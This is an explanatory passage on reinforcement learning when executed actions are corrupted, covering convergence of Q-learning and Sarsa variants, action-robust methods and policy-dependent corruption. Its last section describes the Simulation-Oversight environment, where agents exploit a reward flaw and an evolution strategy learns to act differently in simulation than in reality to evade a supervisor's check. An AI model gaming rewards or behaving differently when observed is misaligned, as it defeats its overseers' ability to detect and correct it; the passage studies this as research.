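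Theorem 5 covers all three by letting x come from any next-action rule Λ_t, which may depend on the current table and may change during training. The theorem has three conditions. The rules Λ_t must approach a limiting rule Λ, uniformly over states and tables. The learning rates must meet the same conditions as in ordinary Q-learning, including that they sum to infinity for each entry. Finally, there must be a table Q^Λ that solves the Bellman equation with next actions drawn from Λ. Under these conditions, Q^Λ is unique and the estimates converge to it with probability 1.

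This generalises older convergence results for Sarsa, which cover both a fixed policy and a policy that keeps exploring but becomes greedy in the limit. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* credits these results to Singh, Jaakkola, Littman and Szepesvári.

In the proof, Langlois and Everitt track each entry's error, which is the difference between Q and Q^Λ. They argue that an update reduces the largest error, on average, to at most γ times its size plus a term that vanishes as Λ_t approaches Λ. They also bound the variance of the updates, and a known lemma on such random processes then implies that the error converges to zero.

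The theorems for the individual algorithms follow from substituting the appropriate Λ. Q-learning converges to Q∗ of the underlying MDP (Theorem 6), and so does Virtual Sarsa if its policy becomes greedy in the limit (Theorem 7). If exploration never fades, Virtual Sarsa's values reflect its exploratory actions, which belong to the intended policy, but not the corruption. Under the same condition of greediness in the limit, Empirical Sarsa converges to a solution of the empirical policy value objective if one exists (Theorem 8), which is not the case for some rules that depend on the whole policy.

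### Exploration in terms of executed actions

All three theorems require every pair of a state and an executed action to occur infinitely often. With a learning rate of 1/n at the nth visit, the rates for each entry add up to infinity exactly when this condition holds. In an ordinary MDP, the agent can ensure this itself. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* gives the usual method, an ε-greedy policy whose ε slowly falls to zero. This method can fail in a MAMDP because the action the agent selects may not be the one executed.

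Suppose a rule always turns Jump into Careful, as a safety filter might. The environment never executes Jump, so the agent never corrects its entry for Jump. Designers sometimes start all entries high to encourage exploration. If the entries start at 12, those for Forward and Careful soon fall to 10 and 7, while Jump stays at 12. From then on, the agent intends Jump at every crossing and gets Careful each time. It earns 6.3 instead of 9, and no amount of random exploration will change this. If the entries had started at 0, the agent would have learned to intend Forward.

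Suppose a rule has the form C(b|s,a), and for every action b in a state s there is some intended action a with C(b|s,a) > 0. An agent with a constant ε will then execute every action infinitely often in each state it keeps visiting. The rule that turns Forward into Jump with probability 0.3 meets this condition. Langlois and Everitt point out that there is no general way to guarantee this for arbitrary rules, and in one of their test environments they made the transitions partly random to ensure exploration. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) similarly states that Orseau and Armstrong's result about interruptions holds for Q-learning only under conditions on exploration.

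### More than one possible limit

Theorem 5 is also stated too generally. Its proof compares the current table with Q^Λ as if Λ selected the same next actions for both, but Λ may select different actions when the values differ. This step is valid if Λ computes the next value from a state's entries using a "non-expansion", meaning that changing every entry by at most δ changes the next value by at most δ. The maximum has this property, and so does any average with fixed weights. This problem does not affect Theorems 6 and 7, because their limiting rule takes the maximum.

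Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, studied Sarsa with a Boltzmann policy, which chooses each action with probability proportional to e^{βQ(s,a)}. Averaging action values under this policy is not a non-expansion, so the Bellman equation need not have a unique solution. In an ordinary MDP with two states and two actions, they found two different tables that solve the equation for a range of β. At β = 16.55 and a constant learning rate of 0.1, the estimates never settled, and random updates moved them back and forth between the two solutions. These two solutions contradict the claim in Theorem 5 that the solution is unique for arbitrary Λ.

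The same problem occurs in Theorem 8, where the next-action rule picks the action with the best entry and then corrupts that action. Suppose the entries on the bridge are 7.1 for Forward and 7 for Careful. The agent intends Forward, and the next value averages 0.7 × 7.1 + 0.3 × (−10) = 1.97. Lowering the entry for Forward by 0.2, to 6.9, makes the agent intend Careful and raises the next value by about 5, to 7.

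This causes no problem on the bridge, because each episode is short enough to solve backwards from the end. In a problem with loops, however, it can produce two solutions. Suppose a state has three actions: Wait gives a reward of 1 and keeps the agent in the same state, Leave gives 9 and ends the episode, and Jump gives −10 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9, and the corruption rule turns Leave into Jump half the time.

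If the agent always intends Wait, the state is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Executing Wait is then worth 10 and executing Leave is worth 9, so Wait is the greedy choice. If the agent always intends Leave, the state is worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−10) = −0.5. Executing Wait is then worth 1 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = 0.55 and executing Leave is still worth 9, so Leave is the greedy choice. Both policies satisfy the empirical policy value objective, even though the state is worth 10 under the first and −0.5 under the second. Empirical Sarsa can end up with either policy, depending on its initial value estimates and random outcomes early in training.

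Q-learning on executed actions always learns to choose Wait in this problem and earns 10, so a method that accounts for only part of the corruption can do worse than one that ignores it.

Theorem 8 needs an extra condition to exclude such cases. One sufficient condition is that, with a fixed probability, the rule replaces the agent's action with a random one that does not depend on the intention. The next value is then a fixed mixture of the maximum and an average, and this mixture is a non-expansion.

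### Why "on-policy" and "off-policy" do not settle the matter

An earlier explanation attributed these differences to whether a method is on-policy or off-policy. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a collection of small test problems for safety, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) reason that an off-policy method such as Q-learning looks for the best policy assuming the agent can follow it, while an on-policy method such as Sarsa adapts to the shortcomings of its own behaviour. Their experiments agreed with this, but compared Q-learning with only one kind of Sarsa.

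With the corruption rule of the bridge example, the division breaks down:

| Learning rule | Type | Entry corrected | Next action in the target | Plan | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Off-policy | Executed | Highest entry | Short, Forward | 3.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | On-policy | Executed | Intended | Short, Forward | 3.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | On-policy | Executed | Executed | Long | 6 |
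| Q-learning | Off-policy | Intended | Highest entry | Short, Careful | 6.3 |
| Sarsa | On-policy | Intended | Intended | Short, Careful | 6.3 |

Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, since it samples the next action from the agent's current policy, yet it learns the same plan as off-policy Q-learning. Langlois and Everitt also count evolution strategies as on-policy, and these aim for a return of 6.3, so on-policy methods account for all three returns. Predicting the plan therefore requires knowing which action's entry the agent updates and where the next action in the target comes from.

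Changing the target's length can have the same effect as changing the algorithm. Some versions of Q-learning add up the rewards from several steps before adding an estimate of the rest. A two-step target for Short includes the reward the agent actually received on the bridge, 10 or −10, so for an agent that intends Forward it averages 3.6 instead of 9. Leike and colleagues noticed this effect with Rainbow, an extension of DQN. With three-step targets, Rainbow quickly learned to avoid an action that would make its later moves random, so they restricted it to one-step targets.

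### Which action the agent records

The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) summarises the analysis by saying that Q-learning and one version of Sarsa ignore the effect of the modification. For Q-learning, this is true only if the agent records the executed actions. If it records the intended ones, it solves the altered MDP. Which action it records can depend on a detail of the software. Leike and colleagues had to change their code to update on the executed action instead of the proposed one to get a Rainbow agent that disregarded interruptions.

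Proving that Q-learning converges therefore does not guarantee a good return. Both versions converge with probability 1 on the bridge, but one earns little more than half the return of the other. The designer has to establish which decision problem the limit solves. Comparing value estimates with actual returns can reveal an error. The agent that records executed actions values Short at 9 however long it trains, but its returns average 3.6. Empirical Sarsa's error is harder to detect this way, because it values Long at 6 and earns 6. The error would show only on the bridge, which the agent has learned to avoid.

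The agent must also record actions consistently. Suppose the environment swaps Forward and Careful, and a programmer credits rewards to intended actions but takes the next action in Sarsa's target from the log of executed ones. The entry for intending Careful is then 10 and the entry for intending Forward is 7. When the agent intends Careful, the environment executes Forward, so the target for Short uses the entry for Forward and comes to 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. The plan earns 9, but the target is lower because the update applies the swap twice, once in the entries and once in the choice of entry.

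When corruption happens in stages, the designer can choose which stages the agent learns to account for. Suppose a supervisor may replace a robot's command, and a worn motor may then fail to carry out the resulting command. If Q-learning records the command sent to the motor, after any change by the supervisor, the learned plan ignores the supervisor's changes but accounts for the motor's failures as part of the environment. This requires that the motor's behaviour depend only on the state and the command it receives, and that the supervisor let each command through often enough for the agent to learn its value.

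## Actions replaced by chance or by an adversary

On the bridge, the corruption affected only Forward, so the agent could avoid it by intending Careful. Many other disturbances can replace any intended action, as when a robot is suddenly pushed or makes a random exploratory move. The simplest model of these disturbances has one parameter, ρ. With probability 1 − ρ the environment executes the intended action, and with probability ρ it executes a replacement that does not depend on the intended action. The replacement may be random, or an adversary may choose it to do the most harm.

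### Two backups

Let Q(s,b) again be the value of executing b in s, and let V(s) be the value of arriving in s while the corruption continues:

Q(s,b) = R(s,b) + γ Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,b) V(s')

In an ordinary MDP, V(s) is the highest of these action values. If the replacement comes from a fixed distribution ν(b|s), such as an even draw from all the actions, then

V(s) = (1 − ρ) max_a Q(s,a) + ρ Σ_b ν(b|s) Q(s,b)

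If an adversary chooses the replacement, then

V(s) = (1 − ρ) max_a Q(s,a) + ρ min_b Q(s,b)

A backup computes the right-hand side from a current estimate of V. Both of these backups are contractions, meaning they bring any two estimates closer together. Discounting multiplies the largest difference between the estimates by at most γ, and a fixed mixture of the maximum with an average or a minimum is a non-expansion, so it cannot widen that difference. Repeated backups therefore converge to a single solution. The Wait and Leave problem had two solutions because the harm depended on what the agent intended, and this model excludes that dependence.

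For the same reason, the best intention is the action with the highest Q. Intending a in s has value (1 − ρ)Q(s,a) plus ρ times the value of the replacement, and the second term is the same for every a. An agent that maximises the empirical policy value ignores the corruption of its present action, but here it still chooses the best intention. Shani and colleagues prove for their exploring agent that the value of choosing an action equals 1 − ρ times the value of executing it, plus a term that depends only on the state.

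### The bridge when every action is at risk

Suppose the corruption now affects every action in both states, with ρ = 0.3. On the bridge, a replacement drawn uniformly from the three actions is worth (10 + 7 − 10)/3 ≈ 2.33 on average, so the bridge is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2.33 = 7.7. An adversary always picks Jump, which lowers the bridge's value to 4.

| | No replacement | Random replacement | Adversary |
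|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the bridge | 10 | 7.7 | 4 |
| Value of executing Short | 9 | 6.93 | 3.6 |
| Value of executing Long | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Best intention at the start | Short | Short | Long |

On the bridge the agent intends Forward in all three cases. Careful no longer offers protection, because an adversary turns it into Jump as often as it does Forward, and intending Careful is worth only 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × (−10) = 1.9. Replacement changes the plan only by changing which states are worth entering. The agent avoids the bridge once ρ exceeds about 0.43 under random replacement, or 1/6 under an adversary.

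The agent can learn either set of values from executed actions by changing Q-learning's target. For an adversary, the target is

r + γ [ (1 − ρ) max_{a'} Q(s',a') + ρ min_{a'} Q(s',a') ]

Gaskett proposed this target in 2003 and called the method pessimistic Q-learning. The method needs no adversary, because it takes the minimum from the agent's own table. But the agent must have tried the worst action to know how bad it is. If the entries start at 0 and the agent has never executed Jump, the target for Short is 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 = 6.3, and the agent heads for the bridge.

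### Cliff walking

An ε-greedy agent that never stops exploring is a case of random replacement with ρ = ε. The standard illustration is cliff walking, from Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses it on a grid of four rows and twelve columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and must reach the bottom right corner, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. Each move gives a reward of −1, except a fall, which gives −100 and returns the agent to the start.

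The shortest route takes 13 moves and runs along the edge. With ε = 0.1 and four possible moves, the chance of any particular wrong move is 0.025 at each step. At eleven squares on this route, including the start, one wrong move causes a fall, so at least 24% of attempts include a fall. Walking one row further from the edge takes two extra moves, but after the first step a fall requires at least two wrong moves. For an agent that will go on exploring, the longer route is clearly better. Its advantage is larger against an adversary with ρ = 0.1, which causes a fall in at least 69% of attempts along the edge.

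Q-learning on executed actions follows the edge and keeps falling off during training, while Sarsa, whose values include the exploratory moves, learns to stay away from it. Shani and colleagues see this as the main reason Sarsa earns more reward than Q-learning during training.

### Planning for continued exploration

Their own approach, exploration-conscious learning, looks for the best policy given that exploration will continue at a fixed rate α. It suits a designer who has no good schedule for reducing α. Their two algorithms differ in which action's value they learn.

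The "expected" version updates the entry for the executed action and uses the backup for random replacement as its target. The "surrogate" version learns the value of choosing an action. The convergence proof for plain Q-learning on chosen actions has a gap, because the agent always chooses the greedy action and leaves exploration to the noise, so it may never choose some of the other actions. Shani and colleagues close the gap by updating the entries for every choice in a state when the noise replaces the agent's action there, since the outcome would have been the same whatever the agent had chosen.

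Their bound on the loss from exploration, αL/(1 − γ), where L is the largest loss from a single exploratory step, gains a second term if the agent's value estimates are wrong by up to δ. The loss is then at most

αL / (1 − γ) + 2(1 − α)γδ / (1 − γ)

The first term grows with α because noise is damaging, while the second shrinks because the agent's mistaken choices take effect less often. Planning with more noise can therefore give a better guarantee when estimates are poor and single mistakes do little harm.

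In a variant of cliff walking where mistakes have severe consequences, the agent has to go through a narrow passage to reach the goal, but it can collect small rewards on the near side. With α = 0.3 everywhere, the best policy is to stay on the near side. Lowering α to 0.1 in the passage and the two states around it improved the results of both exploration-conscious algorithms but not those of Q-learning.

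For larger problems, Shani and colleagues changed the update rules of two standard deep learning agents and kept their other settings the same. In the surrogate version, the change was to store the chosen action in the agent's memory instead of the executed one. They tested five Atari games in which one wrong action can end an episode, and six simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The table gives some of the average scores, first with the training noise and then with little or no noise.

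| Task | Standard, with noise | Surrogate, with noise | Standard, noise reduced | Surrogate, noise reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River Raid | 8,602 | 11,476 | 9,049 | 12,846 |
| Frostbite | 1,191 | 1,908 | 1,720 | 2,686 |
| Breakout | 350 | 357 | 402 | 392 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,255 | 3,848 | 2,729 | 4,579 |
| Hopper | 1,864 | 2,566 | 3,099 | 3,037 |

The theory predicts a higher score with noise, since the agent has learned to cope with that noise. It is more surprising that some gains remain after the noise is reduced, because the standard agent optimizes for exactly that situation. In River Raid and HalfCheetah, the standard agent evidently did not reach its target, perhaps because frequent early failures kept it from gaining useful experience. On Hopper, the advantage disappeared when the noise was reduced. The expected version did worse overall, and on Frostbite it scored only 794 during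 training.

### Two kinds of adversary

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, replaced the random process with an adversary and defined two models. In the probabilistic model, the adversary takes over with probability α, which is the ρ of the backups above. In the noisy model, actions are continuous quantities such as forces, and the environment always executes a blend of the agent's action a and the adversary's action b:

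executed action = (1 − α)a + αb

The probabilistic model is like someone suddenly pushing a robot, while the noisy model is like a steady force, such as the added weight when a robot is heavier than expected.

In both models, the value of an intended policy is its return against the adversary policy that is worst for it. The optimal robust policy maximises this worst-case value. The agent and the adversary are playing a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In such games, it can matter who commits to a policy first, and a player may need to randomise to avoid being predictable.

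In the probabilistic model, the agent's choice affects only the term (1 − ρ)Q(s,a), and the adversary's choice affects only ρQ(s,b). Neither player gains by knowing the other's current choice, so each can play optimally with a deterministic policy, and the order in which they choose does not matter.

In the noisy model, the executed action is a weighted average of the agent's action a and the adversary's action b, (1 − α)a + αb, and the result no longer holds. Tessler and colleagues show this with a problem that has a single state, actions between −1 and 1, and a reward equal to the square of the executed action. With α = 0.2, if the agent always plays 1, the adversary plays −1, so the executed action is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the reward is 0.36. If the agent instead tosses a coin between 1 and −1, the adversary doesn't know which action to counter. The expected reward is then 0.64 + 0.04b²,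 which is at least 0.64 whatever the adversary plays. In general, for α up to 0.5, the best deterministic policy guarantees a reward of (1 − 2α)², while the coin toss guarantees an expected reward of (1 − α)².

In the probabilistic model, an adversary that takes over with probability ρ can still choose the action the agent intended, so it can imitate any weaker disturbance. Liu and colleagues therefore describe ρ as the highest probability of a takeover. The worst-case value is a lower bound on the agent's return under every rule that replaces actions with probability at most ρ, whether at random or by design.

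The original corruption of the bridge, which turned only Forward into Jump, is such a rule. The robust plan for ρ = 0.3 is Long, which earns 6 under this rule. That respects the limit, but an agent that knows the rule can earn 6.3 by taking Short and then Careful. A robust agent never finds this plan because it assumes that every intended action is equally open to corruption.

### Computing a robust policy

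Tessler and colleagues adapt policy iteration to the probabilistic model by alternating between two steps. First, they fix the adversary's policy, which makes the problem an ordinary MDP, so any standard method can find the agent's best response. Then they switch the adversary's action in every state to the one with the lowest value under the two current policies.

Suppose the adversary on the bridge problem begins harmlessly, replacing actions with Short at the start and Forward on the bridge. The agent replies with Short and Forward, and the start is worth 9. The adversary switches to Jump on the bridge and to Long at the start, since Long is the worse action there. The bridge's value falls to 4, so the agent prefers Long, and the start is worth 6. Short is now the worse action at the start, so the adversary switches to it. The agent still intends Long, but the environment executes Short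 30% of the time, and the start is worth 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 3.6 = 5.28. Neither player can now improve, so the procedure stops.

Each round multiplies the distance to the final value by at most γ. In a softer version, the adversary moves only a fraction η of the way towards its new policy, and the factor becomes 1 − η + γη. With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, this factor is 0.99, so the guaranteed convergence is much slower. Tessler and colleagues still expect the soft version to be less sensitive to errors, and they based their deep learning method on it.

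This method extends DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions in which one neural network, the actor, selects actions and another, the critic, estimates their values. Tessler and colleagues add a third network for the adversary. In the probabilistic model, the critic's target weights the value of the actor's next action by 1 − α and the value of the adversary's by α. The actor's update is the DDPG update multiplied by 1 − α. As in the finite case, the actor can be trained as if its current action will not be replaced, because the critic already accounts for later replacements.

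The convergence proof does not carry over to neural networks. The noisy model has a further difficulty because the best policy may have to randomise, but both networks output a single action for each state.

### Results with simulated robots

Tessler and colleagues tuned the method on Hopper, a one-legged robot. They tried five values of α from 0.01 to 0.2, several ratios of actor updates to adversary updates, and three kinds of exploration noise. They trained each combination with five random seeds and tested it over 100 episodes, using robot masses that had not occurred in training. The probabilistic model did best with α between 0.1 and 0.15. The noisy model was often competitive, but small changes in its settings could change the results radically.

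They then tested one configuration of each model, both with α = 0.1, on the other MuJoCo tasks. On most of them, both models beat DDPG, with or without random actions replacing some of the selected ones. On InvertedPendulum, where the agent balances a pole, the probabilistic model did worse than DDPG. The settings had come from a different robot, and Tessler and colleagues suggest that a strong adversary may make balancing the pole impossible, so the agent never learns how. These tests replaced actions at random or changed the robot's mass, so they do not measure performance against the worst-case adversary that the theory assumes.

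The gains without any disturbance would be impossible if the values were exact, because no policy beats the optimal policy of the underlying MDP when nothing interferes. DDPG must therefore have fallen short of that optimum, and training with an adversary must have brought the learner closer to it. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the adversary acts as a regulariser, a constraint that keeps a learner from fitting its training conditions too closely.

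To test whether the gains came from the robust update rule or from the adversary's actions during training, they kept the update rule but collected the data without letting the adversary act. The noisy model kept nearly all of its gain, so the update rule was responsible. The probabilistic model lost its gain unless the adversary also acted during training. It could also beat the baseline without any other exploration noise, so part of its benefit probably comes from the unusual situations the adversary forces the agent into.

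In theory, it should make no difference in the probabilistic model which player trains more thoroughly between the other's updates. But in the experiments with neural networks, giving the adversary more updates than the actor made performance worse.

### How much data does robustness require?

The exact version of Tessler and colleagues' method uses an MDP solver, so the transitions and rewards have to be known. Liu and colleagues drop this requirement and consider undiscounted episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1. Their robust Bellman equations are the backup for an adversary, with γ = 1, applied backwards from the last step, with separate values for each step.

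For a fixed policy, the average value of the policy's actions replaces the maximum, and the minimum stays. A deterministic policy is provably enough here too.

The ARRLC algorithm (Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Certificates) keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of every action value. The gap between the two narrows as data accumulate. The agent intends the action with the highest optimistic value, so it tries actions that might be good. With probability ρ, the algorithm instead executes the action with the lowest pessimistic value, so it also tries actions that might be disastrous. This addresses the weakness of a table built without ever trying Jump. After each episode, the two estimates give an interval, the "certificate" in the algorithm's name, that contains the policy's true worst-case value with high probability.

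Let S and A be the numbers of states and actions, and let K be the number of episodes. Regret is the total shortfall, over all K episodes, between the best worst-case value and that of the policy in use. With high probability, and up to constants and logarithmic factors, ARRLC keeps it below

√(SAH³K) + S²AH³

The algorithm needs about SAH³/ϵ² + S²AH³/ϵ episodes to find a policy within ϵ of the best worst-case value. For large K and small ϵ, the first terms dominate, and they match the known lower bounds for ordinary MDPs. Since ρ = 0 gives an ordinary MDP, no algorithm that handles every ρ can do better by more than logarithmic factors. The lower bounds need not hold for each particular ρ. For example, at ρ = 1 the agent's choices have no effect, so its regret is zero.

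Robustness therefore requires little extra data in this setting. General algorithms for two-player games can also solve the problem, but Liu and colleagues note that these algorithms have sample bounds larger by a factor of A or H². They also offer a simpler variant of their own algorithm that does not estimate transition probabilities. The leading term of its sample bound is SAH⁵/ϵ², which for episodes of 100 steps is 10,000 times as large as the main algorithm's.

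In the experiments, policies were trained with ρ = 0.2 and tested while random actions, or the actions of a fixed adversary, replaced some of their choices. In the cliff-walking task the adversary pushed the walker one square down, and in the pole-balancing task it pushed the cart to the left. ARRLC earned much more reward overall than a similar algorithm without the adversary, and it learned faster than an earlier robust temporal-difference method. The training took place in a simulator, where falling off the cliff does no damage. The regret bound measures the quality of the policies but not the harm done while the algorithm deliberately tries bad actions.

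### The price of caution

A robust plan helps only if the disturbance is bad enough. The next table compares two plans on the bridge problem with ρ = 0.3 in both states. In both plans, the agent intends Forward whenever it is on the bridge.

| Intention at the start | No replacement | Random replacement | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 9 | 6.79 | 3.6 |
| Long | 6 | 6.14 | 5.28 |

Choosing Long, the cautious plan, lowers the value by 3 if there is no disturbance and by 0.65 if the replacements are random, but raises it by 1.68 if there is an adversary. An agent that is unsure whether it faces an adversary or no disturbance should therefore choose Long only if it puts the probability of an adversary above about 64%. Under the minimax criterion, the agent chooses Long whatever that probability is. This is reasonable when a failure would be intolerable or when there is no basis for a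 probability, but it is a poor model of ordinary wear and noise.

*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) reports the same trade-off for a planner that simulates futures before it acts. The planner assumes that transition probabilities may deviate from its model by up to a chosen budget. With budgets of 0.1 and 0.3, it did better when execution was at least as reliable as planned, but its success rate dropped sharply when execution was less reliable. Budgets of 0.7 and 0.9 gave steadier results and did better in the unreliable cases. These errors are in the model of the environment, not specifically in the agent's actions, but the two problems are closely related because Tessler and colleagues prove that their probabilistic model is a special case of planning for uncertain transitions and rewards.

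The choice of ρ is therefore important, and the methods leave it to the designer. ρ need not be constant. Tessler and colleagues mention that α may vary with the state, which would let a designer plan for heavy interference near a cliff and none on open ground.

The basic models have changed little since 2019. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) describes action-robust learning using the two models of Tessler and colleagues and the algorithm of Liu and colleagues. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) calls action robustness "less explored yet critical" and reviews the same two models. It also cites attacks that alter a learner's actions to make the learner prefer the actions the attacker wants. A worst-case value for fixed ρ does not cover this threat, because it assumes that the agent's values are correct, and the attack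 makes them wrong.

In *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation*, Lee and Lee (2025) train a controller for a quadrotor drone against an adversary that applies its own force instead of replacing the controller's command, so they don't have to choose a probability of replacement. The adversary is penalized by η² times the square of its force, so it uses a large force only if it does proportionate harm. The algorithm adjusts η during training to find a small value that keeps the controller's total cost below η² times the total squared force. In simulation, the controller followed its path at lower cost than standard methods under severe disturbances. However, the bound applies to the adversary that training produced, and it extends to all disturbances only if that adversary is the worst one possible.

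## Corruption that depends on the whole policy

When a gust of wind replaces a robot's action, the replacement doesn't depend on how the robot chose the action. A supervisor, however, might look at the probability the policy gives to each action, or test the policy in one situation to decide whether to let it act in others. The corruption rule then depends on the whole policy and is written P_A(b|π,s). Much of what is true for rules of the form C(b|s,a) no longer holds.

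### Why no altered MDP exists

The altered MDP requires a fixed reward and fixed transition probabilities for each intended action. Suppose a rule on the bridge changes Forward to Jump whenever the policy chooses Forward with probability at least 0.9. Intending Forward then earns 10 under some policies and −10 under others, so R_C(Bridge, Forward) has no single value.

How much of the theory survives depends on which part of the policy matters. If only the probabilities in the current state matter, we can treat the whole distribution p = π(·|s) as the agent's action. With Q(s,b) again the value of executing b, the best achievable value satisfies

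V(s) = sup_p Σ_b P_A(b|p,s) Q(s,b)

where sup is the least upper bound, which no p may actually reach. This backup is still a contraction, so it has one solution, and the agent can still optimise one state at a time. But it now has infinitely many actions to choose from, and the best one may be a genuine mixture. If the rule also depends on what the policy does in other states, even this construction fails, and the agent has to compare whole policies.

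### A rule that leaves no greedy policy

Langlois and Everitt prove that the empirical policy value objective sometimes has no solution. Their example has a single decision state, three actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Action 1 gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode, action 2 gives −2 and ends it, and action 3 gives 1 and returns the agent to the same state. The corruption rule replaces action 3 with action 2 if the policy chooses action 3 with certainty, and otherwise changes nothing.

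Executing action 1 is always worth 2 and executing action 2 is always worth −2, so a greedy policy never intends action 2. Let α be the probability of action 3 and 1 − α the probability of action 1. For α below 1,

Q(3) = 1 + 0.9 [ (1 − α) · 2 + α Q(3) ]

which gives

Q(3) = (2.8 − 1.8α) / (1 − 0.9α)

This is above 2 for every such α, because the numerator exceeds 2(1 − 0.9α) by 0.8. The greedy choice is therefore action 3, with certainty. But at α = 1 the rule takes effect, Q(3) falls to 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8, and action 1 becomes the greedy choice. No policy is greedy for its own values. (The algebra printed in the paper differs from this, but its conclusion stands.)

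The example has no optimal policy either. For α below 1, the state's value is (2 − α)/(1 − 0.9α), which rises from 2 at α = 0 towards 10 as α approaches 1. At α = 1, the value drops to −2. The agent can therefore improve on any α below 1 by choosing a slightly higher one.

Exploration during training can hide the problem, because an ε-greedy agent never chooses action 3 with certainty and so never triggers the rule. With ε = 0.1, an agent that favours action 3 earns about 5.8, and its return approaches 10 as ε falls. If the designer then switches exploration off, the return drops to −2.

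### The inverting bandit

A bandit is a decision problem with one state. In Langlois and Everitt's inverting bandit, each episode lasts one step and three actions give rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The environment executes action b with probability

P_A(b|π) = exp(−3π(b)) / Σ_a exp(−3π(a))

so the more probable an action is under the policy, the less often it takes place. This rule has no jumps, and an optimal policy exists.

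Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa and Empirical Sarsa all learned to intend the first action with certainty. The environment then executes it only 2.4% of the time and each of the others 48.8% of the time, for an average reward of −0.46. Their value estimates are not the problem, since the first action really is the best one to execute. The evolution strategy did much better. Averaged over 100 runs, its policy gave the three actions probabilities of 0.02, 0.33 and 0.65, and earned 0.55. (REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, ended at −0.54.)

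Intending the worst action with certainty would earn 0.46, so the best policy has to randomise, which is never necessary in an ordinary finite MDP. The agent wants to suppress both the second and the third action. Each increase in an action's probability suppresses it less than the one before, so the agent does better by dividing the probability between the two. Maximising the formula gives probabilities of about one third for the second action and two thirds for the third, with a reward of about 0.575.

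Crediting rewards to intended actions, which solved the problem for C(b|s,a), doesn't help when corruption depends on the whole policy. Under any fixed policy, the executed action has the same distribution whichever action the agent drew, so all three intended actions give the same average reward.

### Oversight by simulation

In the Simulation-Oversight environment, the rule depends on the policy's behaviour in a different state. The agent begins in a state called Choice, where it can opt to do a task in simulation (Sim) or in reality (Real). With probability 0.1 it ends up in the other one. It can then complete the task as intended or exploit a flaw in the reward function:

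| State | Complete | Exploit | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sim | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Real | 2 | 3 | −3 |

When the agent reaches Real, a supervisor first runs its policy in Sim. If the simulated action is Exploit, the supervisor forces the real action to be Abort. The discount factor is 1.

Langlois and Everitt trained each of four algorithms 100 times, for ten million steps per run, and every run of a given algorithm produced the same policy. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa choose Real and intend Exploit in both places. The supervisor catches them and aborts every time they reach Real, so their expected return is 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6. Empirical Sarsa also intends Exploit in both places, but it predicts the aborts and chooses Sim, which earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6. An agent that chose Real and completed the task in both places would earn 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8. The evolution strategy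 earns the most, 2.7, by learning to behave differently in the simulation and in reality.

The three value-based learners started with a return close to 2, because their tie-breaking order happened to make them choose Real and Complete, and learning then made them worse. From the policy that completes the task everywhere, switching to Exploit appears to gain 1 in Sim and 1 in Real. Making both changes lowers the return from 1.8 to −2.6, because the choice in Sim determines whether the agent may act in Real. The policy improvement theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that changing an action in one state does not change the consequences of actions in other states.

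Langlois and Everitt say that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are arguably preferable for the designer here despite their low return, because they make the flaw in the reward function obvious to the supervisor.

### Stable and optimal policies

People can also respond to a policy without changing the agent's actions. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an autonomous car that chooses each day between careful and aggressive driving. If other drivers cannot tell which it has chosen, careful driving may compare well with aggressive driving. If they know that the car is always careful, they may cut it off, which slows careful driving and reduces its safety benefit.

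Mathematically, this is close to a corruption rule that depends on the policy. In both cases the rewards and transitions that follow a choice depend on π. Let J(π',π) be the return from following π' in the environment that π brings about. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two properties:

- A policy π is performatively optimal if it maximises J(π,π).
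- A policy π is performatively stable if J(π,π) ≥ J(π',π) for every policy π'.

A stable policy is optimal in the environment it creates. It isn't necessarily the best policy overall, because another policy might create a better environment.

The usual way to look for a stable policy is repeated retraining. The designer deploys a policy, waits for the environment to respond, solves the resulting MDP as if it were fixed, and deploys the solution. Suppose the first policy in Simulation-Oversight completes the task everywhere, so the supervisor lets every real action through. If that response is treated as fixed, the optimal policy chooses Real and exploits in both places, for an apparent return of 2.8. Once deployed, it earns −2.6, because the supervisor now aborts every real task. Retraining against this new response gives a policy that chooses Sim and exploits, which earns 0.6. The supervisor's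 response doesn't change, so retraining stops.

Every stable policy in this environment earns 0.6, because exploiting in Sim always looks better when the supervisor's response is held fixed. The policy with the best return, 2.7, is not stable. To a designer who held the environment fixed, exploiting in Sim would appear to add 0.1 to that return, but it would actually lower it by 5.3.

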